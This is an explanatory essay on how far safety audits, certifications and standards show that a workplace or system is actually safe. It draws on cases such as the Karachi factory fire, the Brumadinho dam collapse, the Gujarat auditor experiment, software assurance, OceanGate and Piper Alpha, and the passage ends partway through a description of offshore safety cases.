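On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed about 260 people. The windows had bars and only one exit was open, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, the New York non-profit that runs the standard, confirms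 the date in its *Q & A* (2012).

Two inspectors visited the factory to check the nine areas the certificate covered, including child labour, minimum wages, and health and safety, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. Much of what they had to check was paperwork. RINA (2018) says the standard encourages organisations to develop a management system, and *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes the certificate as the result of an audit of policies, procedures and documentation.

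Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* says that RINA did not visit the factory and that its Pakistani partner, RI&CA, did the work. After the fire, Social Accountability International investigated and reported that the auditors had missed falsified documents and that the factory had denied them access to parts of the building. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* says the audits did not reveal that the factory had barred windows, lacked fire exits, and was operating illegally.

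RINA's defence is that the factory complied when the auditors came but had apparently stopped complying by the day of the fire. This could be true of a locked door, which a manager can lock in a second, but it is harder to believe of barred windows and missing exits, which seldom change in three weeks. The factory also kept the auditors out of some rooms, so they could not have known whether those rooms complied.

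Factory owners or the brands they supply usually hire and pay such auditors, according to ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*. ECCHR, a European legal organisation that works with the victims' families, argues that competition pushes auditors to keep costs and standards low, and that owners who want a certificate without spending money on safety look for lenient auditors. Brands demand certificates while pressing suppliers for lower prices. ECCHR campaigns in this dispute, but the Gujarat experiment below supports its account of the incentives.

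The certificate may also have made things worse. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) includes the argument that neither the factory's owners nor its main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, had an incentive to improve a factory that already had a safety certificate.

Court cases have dealt more with the fire than with the audit. Families sued KiK in Dortmund in 2015. The judges accepted jurisdiction in August 2016 but dismissed the claim in January 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had expired. In September 2020 an anti-terrorism court in Karachi sentenced two men to death for deliberately starting the fire after an extortion attempt, and the Sindh High Court upheld the sentences in 2023. Italian prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, which moved in 2016 to Genoa, where RINA has its headquarters. Survivors and labour groups also filed a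 complaint with the Italian body responsible for complaints under the OECD's guidelines for companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says that after months of mediation RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits.

The arson verdict doesn't settle whether the certificate was a reliable sign of safety, because people need to be able to escape a fire whoever started it. A digital simulation by the research agency Forensic Architecture suggested that hundreds of lives could have been saved if someone had found and corrected the safety failings.

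### The dam at Brumadinho

The dam near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, held back tailings, the wet waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale. It was 86 metres high, and its builders had raised it by the "upstream" method, in which each new section of wall rests partly on waste already in the dam. On 25 January 2019 it collapsed and killed 270 people.

Brazilian rules required regular statements that the dam was stable. The German certification company TÜV SÜD issued them through its Brazilian branch on 13 June and 26 September 2018, according to Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine*. Unlike the SA8000 certificate, these statements concerned only the risk of dam failure, which was the hazard that killed people.

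Auditors found cracks in the drainage channels of Vale's tailings dam in Brazil but said the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability. Their report made 17 recommendations, including instruments that could detect tiny movements in the soil. Vale called the recommendations routine and said it had attended to all of them (Insurance Journal, *Brazil Miner Vale Knew Its Tailings Dam Had Higher Risk of Collapse*, 2019).

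World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) shows that the auditors had little reliable data. The piezometers, which measure water pressure inside a dam, gave unreliable readings, and none of the inclinometers, which measure ground movement, had been installed correctly. The stability calculation depended on the water-pressure data and produced a factor of safety of 1.09.

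A factor of safety is the strength of the dam divided by the strength it needs to stay up, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. This dam's factor was 1.09, so it had 9% more strength than it needed. If its true strength was a tenth lower than the engineers estimated, its true factor was 0.98. The calculation also indicated that the whole dam would fail at once if the tailings liquefied, that is, suddenly lost their strength and flowed. The auditors had no information about what might trigger this.

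An inquiry committee appointed by Vale's board, known by its Portuguese initials CIAEA, found that TÜV SÜD then lowered the required minimum factor of safety below the calculated figure, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recounts. The scientific article TÜV SÜD cited was not meant to set minimum factors of safety. The BBC reported from seized emails that the analyses had failed to reach the official level, and that TÜV SÜD then attached conditions to the certification, such as no explosions near the site. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces the BBC's account, notes that this condition was unlikely to be met in mining country.

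Vale paid the auditors. CIAEA found that TÜV SÜD had also accepted a much larger consultancy contract from Vale around the time of the audit, and warned that this practice could compromise auditors' judgement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, prosecutors alleged that Vale executives pressed a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign the declaration or risk losing the contract. CIAEA criticised Vale too, but it worked for Vale's board, which had an interest in the auditor sharing the blame.

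After the collapse, Vale cited compliance as evidence of safety, telling reporters that the dam had "all its certificates of safety and stability", according to Mining Technology. An internal Vale report from October 2018 had listed liquefaction and internal erosion as the most likely causes of a failure, but Vale's chief financial officer said that senior managers never saw it. TÜV SÜD said that its declaration described the dam's condition when it sent the document to Vale, and that the accompanying report was very comprehensive. If the report was that comprehensive, anyone who read only the declaration missed most of what the auditors knew.

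An expert panel later blamed a faulty design. The foot of the dam blocked a creek that had once drained groundwater, so water kept rising inside the structure, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History*.

In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, with homicide, and the case later moved to the federal courts. Relatives of victims also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where hearings opened in 2021. The findings about the lowered threshold and the consultancy contract came from CIAEA, not a judge.

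### When the audited firm does not pay

These two cases were discovered because people died, so they can't show how often auditors distort their reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off those who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not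 taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the other half with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the fee.
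- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the backchecks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

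Auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance under the new system, in which plants did not choose and pay them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the old reports were false mainly because of incentives, and training the auditors would not have helped much.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system had average readings 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The standard deviation was 203 and the legal limit was 30. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because they were far above the limit. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to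 between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants that had been far over the limit polluted less but still broke the rule. Judged by compliance alone, the reform would have seemed to do almost nothing, even though it reduced the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

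The experiment tested the four parts together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Smoke and waste water are unusually easy to audit, because a second team can repeat the measurement and compare the results.

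### What auditors look at

Honest auditors can still look at the wrong things. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) read 44 major accident reports and collected the passages where investigators described what an audit could have done but did not. They found nine kinds of failure, which fell into four groups. Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, dealt inadequately with known problems that were getting worse, left people confused about what the audit was for, or missed critical hazards while concentrating on paperwork or praising a site's performance.

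The study sampled accident reports, so it could not include audits that prevented an accident. Investigators also find it easier to see what an auditor should have noticed once they know what happened. The study gives a good list of ways audits fail, but does not show how often they do.

*Audit masquerade*, another 2024 paper by the same researchers, examines audits as a source of comfort. In a podcast on the paper, Hutchinson asks whether audits examine hazardous daily work or are "mostly rustling paperwork at the expense of real operational hazards". Anyone who receives an audit report can apply a similar test by counting how many of its corrective actions would change a document and how many would change a physical hazard. An audit full of new signatures and revised procedures would do badly. The Brumadinho audit would do fairly well, because its concerns were mainly about drainage and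 monitoring, but the dam got its declaration anyway. It also matters whether a site can get its certificate before it makes the repairs.

### Payment, scope and skill

Auditors who depend on the firms they audit have a reason to report what the firm wants. Gujarat's reforms address this, and at Brumadinho they would have removed the alleged threat to withdraw the audit contract. A ban on selling consultancy to audit clients would deal with the consultancy contract. A second reading is harder to arrange for a dam, however, because another engineer at Brumadinho would have had to use the same faulty instruments. The regulator could instead set the minimum factor of safety before anyone does the calculation, so that an auditor who gets a low result cannot look for a lower threshold.

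Making certifiers legally liable might also help. ECCHR complains that certificates generate a great deal of trust while certifiers face almost no legal risk. The families' slow progress against RINA lends some support to this complaint.

Paying auditors centrally probably won't fix audits that only check documents, because an auditor who reads a falsified fire-safety record in the manager's office can still pass the factory. ECCHR says that owners often know the date of an audit in advance and that auditors often don't interview workers away from the factory, where they could speak freely. Unannounced visits and outside interviews would address both problems. A rule that a locked room counts as a failed audit would have caught Ali Enterprises. After the fire, Social Accountability International had inspectors make unannounced fire-safety visits to its certified factories in Pakistan. But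 if Power is right that auditing turns into ritual, surprise visits will eventually become routine too, and someone will need to check whether auditors still find problems.

**Auditors who can't judge the hazard** may be honest and thorough and still get it wrong. Spotting a forged payslip takes different skills from working out whether several hundred people can leave a building in time, but under SA8000 the same two inspectors had to do both. The remedy is to send a fire engineer or to leave fire safety off the certificate. Using specialists doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Three weeks after the Brumadinho collapse, Vale's board set up the Independent Committee for Extraordinary Advisory on Dam Safety, which added expertise but still answered to the company whose dams it reviewed.

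Sometimes nobody has enough information to judge whether a site is safe. At Brumadinho, no one knew what might trigger liquefaction, and the instruments were poor. The engineers could not tell whether the dam was safe, but they were asked to attest that it was stable. A regulator could treat "cannot tell" as a refusal to certify, which would give the owner a strong reason to repair the instruments.

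## When is meeting a standard good evidence of safety?

Accident reports tend to make standards look worse than they are, because inquiries follow disasters like those at Ali Enterprises and Brumadinho, while nobody investigates a factory that fitted a second exit because a standard required one.

A standard can pass on the lessons of past accidents to people who never saw them. An engineer designing a petrol depot has probably never seen a tank overflow, but a committee that has read the reports of past overflows can tell her to put an alarm on every tank. In *VSR & Certification*, a set of slides on certifying software, Rushby (2006) gives the successive editions of DO-178, aviation's software standard, as an example of how standards "institutionalize lessons learned". He adds that standards suit new problems and new methods less well.

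A rule about alarms is also easy to check. An inspector can count the alarms and fine the owner for a missing one before any petrol spills. A general duty to run a safe depot is harder to enforce, because the owner and the inspector may disagree about what it requires until there is a fire.

Such rules help most at the worst sites, since a careful company would probably have fitted the alarms anyway. An estimated 14,000 American workers died on the job in 1970, about 18 in every 100,000, according to congressional testimony by David Michaels, a former head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. He says conditions have much improved since then, and credits employers, workers and safety professionals as well as OSHA. The long trend doesn't show how much each of them contributed, or how much of the improvement came from jobs moving out of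 mines and mills into offices. Comparing similar workplaces is a better test of what the rules achieve.

### What inspections do to injuries

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.1% to 17.7% for injuries and 8.3% to 51.3% for costs.

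The random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, and injury rates tend to fall back after a spike whether or not anyone visits. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the benefit of inspections. The researchers also counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that OSHA makes companies keep, because inspectors often tell a company to fill in its log more completely, which makes injuries appear to rise. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

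Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial is a little generous. A Department of Labor review, which has the same title as the paper, points out that the researchers did not know the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves, by industry, region and number of employees. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The review rated the evidence "moderate", with some confidence in the result because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

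A larger study with true random assignment found a smaller effect. OSHA had used a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the researchers followed 13,251 workplaces that were in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* that, over four years, the workplaces OSHA selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. For those that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

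The 4% figure is conservative, because within the next three years OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not selected. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection under the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by sending its inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most injuries.

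These studies are about inspections, but they also provide some evidence about the rules. Levine argued that if the rules had been costly and useless, enforcing them would have slowed the firms' growth without making anyone safer, and the California data showed the opposite. His argument applies only to rules that firms began to follow because of the inspection. It also can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the inspection itself, since inspectors give firms information and make managers think about safety for a while.

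### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. It required companies to have certain processes and procedures, so a certificate was evidence almost entirely of process. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records from 1995 to 2016, held by some of the largest certification bodies, with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

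The researchers found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then appeared to reduce cases by a further 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. The researchers estimated these reductions by pairing each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and comparing how the two changed over time.

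BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022) puts the number of certified workplaces at roughly 300 and says the research could "conclusively prove" the benefit. BSI sells certification, and its claim is too strong because matching certified workplaces with uncertified ones can only account for recorded differences. A company that appoints a new manager who cares about safety might both apply for a certificate and have fewer injuries, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the certificate.

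*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001*, which followed workplaces from before certification, found no such benefit. It compared workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before they were certified, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no decrease in reportable accidents as a whole. Either safer workplaces are more likely to seek certification, or the adopters had made their improvements before they were certified.

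Levine gave Congress an example of how selection can make a useless scheme look effective. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise workplaces with good safety management, and OSHA reports that members have injury rates far below their industry averages. But a below-average rate is a condition of membership. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. After two years some will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have low injury rates that seem to have improved since they adopted the methods.

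When safer firms are the ones that get certified, a buyer can use the certificate to find a safe supplier, even if certification did nothing to make that supplier safer. A regulator considering making certification compulsory needs it to improve safety, because once every firm must have a certificate, careless firms will have one too, and buyers will learn little from it.

All these studies also measure injuries that are common enough to count. The California data cover 5,593 firm-years, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. If some type of disaster struck one firm in 10,000 each year, the expected number in the data would be about 0.56, too few to show whether inspections prevented it. A fall in ordinary injuries is weak evidence that inspections also prevent such disasters.

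### Process and product evidence in software

This problem is extreme in software. Software does not wear out, so its failures usually come from mistakes made in writing the program or its requirements. Aviation allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years, and nobody can test for that long.

Predicting the failure rate from development records doesn't solve the problem either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on doing this, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

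Software standards mostly prescribe how developers should work. They sort software into levels according to how bad a failure would be, and require more rigorous techniques at higher levels. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked whether there was any evidence that risk falls as the level rises.

Weaver, McDermid and Kelly developed the criticism in *Software Safety Arguments*. Under the usual standards, they wrote, the developer and the assessor both accept that following the process produces software that is safe enough, but the evidence does not necessarily demonstrate it. Experience in service seldom settles the question, because it is hard to detect software's part in an accident and companies treat their failure data as commercially sensitive. The paper cited an analysis of the C-130J military transport's software as some evidence that a prescribed process may not always deliver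 the required assurance.

They proposed starting from the ways software can contribute to a hazard and asking for evidence about each one. Suppose a program at the petrol depot must close a valve within two seconds of an alarm. The most relevant evidence, which they call direct evidence, would be an analysis of the longest time the program can take. Backing evidence would show that the direct evidence is sound, for example that the engineers analysed the version the depot uses and were competent to do so. If that were not enough, a good record from the same program at other depots could reinforce it.

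The three engineers also warned against simply adding pieces of evidence together. If the program depends on four pieces of hardware and two analyses each cover two of them, both may cover the same two. Two analyses that rely on the same faulty diagram of the program can both be wrong. Instead of levels, the engineers recommended at least two independent pieces of evidence for every safety-critical goal.

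This is more closely tied to the hazard than a list of techniques is, but the engineers said that they still needed to validate their approach, so there was no more proof that it worked than there was for the standards. McDermid had also conceded in 2001 that developers could not readily use either approach to show that they had reduced software risks to as low as reasonably practicable, as British safety practice requires.

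In 2006, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, both at York, called for a balance between product and process evidence. A test result is weak evidence if nobody knows which version of the program the engineers tested, so an argument about the product needs process evidence too. But they wanted each piece of process evidence tied to its effect on the product's safety. On this view, "we reviewed the code" is a poor argument. It would be better to say that someone who had not written the valve program checked every path that could delay the valve, and to list what they found.

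In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford contrast software certification, which concentrates on the process, with baby walker certification, which requires precisely defined tests and measurements of the product. They want software to be treated more like the baby walker. But a committee can write a complete list of tests for baby walkers because they can hurt a child in only a fairly small number of known ways. A list of product tests is also a standard, and a product can pass every test on it and still have a hazard that the list omits.

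Nuclear operators sometimes buy digital devices that were not developed to nuclear standards. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* explains that operators traditionally justified such a device by its development process, because compliance with accepted practice "was deemed to imply adequate safety". They either reviewed the developer's records or relied on an existing certificate. The paper describes a trend over about twenty years towards making specific claims about a device and supporting each one with evidence.

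### Writing down the missing premise

C. Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, tried to work out why compliance with DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the aviation software standard, should make software safe. The standard sets objectives for developers but does not directly explain how meeting them achieves its purpose. Holloway reconstructed the argument and wrote it out as an assurance case, which is a structured argument like a safety case. He was writing down premise 2 of the compliance argument, that systems which meet the standard are acceptably safe. Rushby likewise observes in his slides that standards of this sort leave implicit that "the prescribed processes achieve the safety goals".

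Writing out the argument behind a standard gives critics specific claims to challenge. *Using argumentation to evaluate software assurance standards* (Kelly and Graydon, 2013) proposed doing this for standards in general and tried it on the Common Criteria, a standard for the security of computer products. The method takes little effort and can reveal gaps in a standard's reasoning, but a coherent argument can still rest on a false assumption about how well a technique works.

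Testing whether a standard works requires data. Patrick Graydon and Holloway wrote in 2015 that people often argue software is fit for safety-critical use because it conforms to a standard, although little is known about whether such standards work. They called relying on an untested standard an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data needed to judge the result.

The best evidence for the aviation standard, DO-178, is its record. Researchers in the field generally say that software failing to meet its requirements has never caused a fatal airliner crash, despite decades of flying in aircraft that depend heavily on software. The standard probably contributed to this record, but it is hard to tell how much, because airlines and manufacturers also use backup systems, experienced engineers and a good system for reporting incidents. There is no comparable fleet of airliners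 whose makers took these other measures but ignored DO-178.

The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous, as with the 737 MAX. DO-178C starts from the requirements for the whole aircraft, and other processes are supposed to ensure that those are safe. A count of fatal crashes omits near misses too. In October 2008, the flight control computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 mishandled bursts of false angle-of-attack data, and the aircraft twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people but killing nobody.

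### What a gap in coverage costs

Meeting a standard can remove most of a plant's risk while leaving a serious hazard untouched. Suppose a plant has ten hazards, each of which causes an equally bad disaster once in 1,000 years on average, so the plant can expect a disaster about once in 100 years. Meeting the standard makes nine of these disasters a hundred times less likely but does nothing about the tenth. The yearly risk falls by 89%, from 0.01 to 0.00109, and the omitted hazard accounts for 0.001 of what remains.

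This is an excellent result, and missing one hazard is no reason to dismiss the standard. But that hazard now makes up 92% of the remaining risk. If the plant made its controls on the other nine ten times better still, the total would fall by only about 7%, while halving the risk from the tenth would cut it by 46%. As compliance improves, reducing the risk from hazards outside the standard removes a larger share of what remains.

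Now suppose people underestimated the tenth hazard, and it really causes a disaster once in 100 years. Full compliance then cuts the true risk by only 47%.

| Tenth hazard | Before the standard | After full compliance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | A disaster every 100 years | A disaster every 917 years | 89% |
| Once in 100 years | A disaster every 53 years | A disaster every 99 years | 47% |

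The managers would believe that the plant has a disaster every 917 years, when the true figure is 99. After all that work, the plant is about as dangerous as they first thought. Hazards that a committee left out are probably more likely than the others to have been underestimated, since nobody has studied them as closely. The trench earthquake missing from the standard at Fukushima Daiichi was one such hazard.

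### What a pass is worth

The value of passing an audit as evidence of safety depends on how often unsafe systems pass it too. Suppose we are 70% confident that a system is safe before its audit. Out of 1,000 such systems, we would expect 700 to be safe and 300 unsafe. If 95% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones pass, then 665 safe systems and 240 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes has a 665 in 905 chance of being safe, or about 73%, so the audit has raised our confidence by about three percentage points.

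If only 10% of the unsafe systems pass, 30 get through instead of 240, and confidence that a passing system is safe rises to about 96%. The safe systems passed just as often in both cases, so knowing that good companies pass the audit easily doesn't tell us how good the audit is as evidence of safety.

A weak audit can still be useful when a system fails it. In the first case, 35 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones fail, so our confidence that a system is safe drops from 70% to 37% if it fails. Organisations should therefore take failing a weak audit much more seriously than passing one, but many dispute failures and celebrate passes.

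Repeating a weak audit doesn't help much either. It would take about 13 independent passes of the weak audit to match one pass of the strict audit. If the audits all use the same checklist, an unsafe system that passes the first is likely to pass the rest. This is how people acquire the false assurance that Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

The 80% was a fair choice. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors under the old system passed 93% of a group of plants, though 59% of them were over the limit for airborne particles. Even if every plant that failed was over the limit, 88% of those over the limit (52 of every 59) must have passed. A pass would have raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%. The comparison is rough because a plant's pollution can change between visits.

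Few organisations know this number for their own audits. They could estimate it by planting harmless but recognisable faults, as the depots in the earlier example might, or by having a second team repeat some of the checks. Without an estimate, a pass deserves more trust when the technology is familiar, many similar systems have been in use for years and the auditors sometimes fail people. A new kind of submarine doesn't meet these conditions, but lifts do, because builders have installed many of them and committees have had more than a century to learn how they hurt people.

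### OceanGate

OceanGate, an American company that sold places on dives to the wreck of the *Titanic*, used these weaknesses as a reason to avoid outside certification. Ships and submersibles usually go through "classing", in which an independent classification society checks the design, the construction and the finished vessel against its rules. No society had classed OceanGate's submersible, *Titan*, which had a hull made largely of carbon fibre, an unusual material for a vessel that carries people to such depths.

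The company explained why in a 2019 blog post. It said that classing was not enough to ensure safety because most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes, not mechanical failure, and classing checks the vessel but not whether the operator runs it properly. It also complained that bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation would hold up progress.

Much of this is true, and Christopher Hart made a similar point about aircraft, but it doesn't mean a company can do without the check. In the example of the ten hazards, a plant that rejected the standard because it missed one would go from a disaster every 917 years back to one every 100. An operator's mistakes also add to the danger from the hull, so they are no reason to worry less about it.

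A reasonable version of OceanGate's argument is that if no existing standard fits a new design, a company can offer its own evidence that is at least as good, such as repeated tests of full-size hulls until they fail. OceanGate relied heavily on a monitoring system whose sensors detected the sound of cracking in the hull and measured how it deformed under pressure. This system provided evidence about the product itself and addressed the right hazard.

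On 18 June 2023 *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck, and all five people on board died. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that the accident was preventable. It named OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of the vessel as the main contributing factors. During the 2022 expedition the monitoring system had produced data that OceanGate should have analysed and acted on, but the company took no action, carried out no preventive maintenance, and did not store *Titan* properly before the next season.

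The investigators also found large differences between OceanGate's written safety procedures and what it did in practice. OceanGate distrusted certification, but its own written procedures weren't good evidence of safety either, and nobody outside the company had the job of checking the submersible against them. The board also blamed the regulations, which it considered inadequate for submersibles and other vessels of novel design, and said that OceanGate had used intimidation, allowances for scientific work and its good reputation to avoid scrutiny.

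If a classification society had assessed *Titan*, the society's rules might not have covered a carbon fibre hull, and a certificate would then have been weak evidence of safety. But the society could also have refused to class the vessel or demanded tests that OceanGate had not done. Either response would have given the passengers a reason not to dive.

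## Do goal-setting rules and safety cases prevent the problem?

No committee could have written detailed rules for a submersible like *Titan* before somebody thought of building one. A goal-setting rule avoids this problem because it specifies the result an organisation must achieve and lets the organisation choose the means. Britain adopted such rules for most workplaces in 1974 and for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s. Each time, an official inquiry had concluded that detailed rules could distract people from danger.

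### The Robens report

In 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain, the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the country's safety laws. The committee published its report, *Safety and Health at Work*, in July 1972. Payne (2018) reproduced the whole report in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* for an Australian inquiry into unpaid wages, because he thought it showed that inspection alone cannot make employers comply.

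The committee's main complaint was that "there is too much law". Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations governed safety at work, and the committee believed that this volume had led people to see safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies". Managers who expect an inspector to tell them what is wrong have less reason to look for themselves, and no inspectorate could regularly visit hundreds of thousands of workplaces.

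The rules also lagged behind changes in the work. Regulations from 1903 still governed cutting files by hand, and others dealt with a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that, under two of the main Acts, officials took an average of five years to turn a first draft into a regulation, and once took fifteen. About five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, including schools and hospitals.

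In 1969, the local fire brigade visited Dudgeons Wharf in London to give advice while contractors were demolishing old oil tanks. The fire officers thought the site might legally be a factory, and so the Factory Inspectorate's responsibility. The factory inspector could not tell whether factory law or construction law applied, and asked his superior. Two weeks later, with the question still open, a tank exploded and killed six people. The Robens committee argued that officials had to work out which law applied when they should have been asking who knew most about the tanks. It did not claim that the legal confusion caused the explosion.

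The committee also noted that perhaps only one in six of the common accidents, such as falls, involved a breach of a specific regulation. Inspectors who watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 found clear breaches behind only 50 of 270 accidents. These figures are weaker evidence against detailed rules than they look. If the rules on guarding machinery worked perfectly, no accident would involve an unguarded machine, and all the remaining accidents would be of kinds the rules did not cover. The chief inspector of factories had written that a very large number of the accidents that physical safeguards could prevent no longer happened.

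The committee's most disputed claim was that "apathy" was the most important cause of accidents. Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong objected a year later that workers took risks because of pressure to keep up production, which a change of attitude would not remove. Ashton replies to such critics that the committee told directors to examine their own attitudes first. He also records that the Trades Union Congress (TUC) at first opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. The committee quickly dismissed the TUC's request for more inspectors and higher fines.

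Parliament took most of the committee's advice in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", whether or not a regulation mentions the danger. This single Act replaced what the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system* calls a confusing tangle. A new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), took over from several inspectorates.

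Deaths at work have since fallen from 651 employees in 1974 to fewer than 150 workers a year in the early 2020s. But the factory death rate had already fallen by about three-quarters between the 1900s and the 1960s, under the detailed rules that the committee criticised. Many dangerous industries have also shrunk since then, so the long decline is poor evidence for either kind of rule. The Act is still Britain's principal safety law. Brodie (2025), in *Work and Health*, praises a book that describes the Act's first fifty years as a regulatory failure.

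### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The fires that followed killed 167 people. The government's main safeguard had been a certificate of fitness for each platform. An independent certifying authority issued the certificates and surveyed the platforms every year. Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, shows that the authority had surveyed Piper Alpha between January and April that year. Officials from the Department of Transport had examined its fire-fighting equipment in February and reported that it was satisfactory.

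The platform had fire pumps, but its managers switched them to manual starting whenever divers were in the water, so that the intakes would not suck the divers in. On the night of the disaster, nobody could reach the controls to start the pumps. An inspector could have tested every pump in February without learning about this practice.

The platform's owner, Occidental, had also added gas compression equipment after the platform was designed and assumed that the existing firewall would still give enough protection, according to a speaker in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018). This is the same error as connecting a faster pipeline to a depot without moving the alarm.

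Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), he thought the old regulations imposed solutions when they should have set objectives. He warned that compliance could take precedence over wider safety considerations, and that the rules would discourage sound innovations. He wanted the main regulations to state objectives and the guidance to be optional. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, but the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons that some detailed rules would remain (Hansard, 1990).

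### How an offshore safety case works

The centre of the new system was the safety case, which Parliament required for every offshore installation from 1993. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company that operates a platform, or owns a mobile drilling rig, writes a safety case for that installation. Mansfield (1992) describes this as making operators regulate themselves and then demonstrate that they have done so.
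2. The company identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a gas explosion or a ship hitting the platform's legs, and assesses how likely and how severe each one is.
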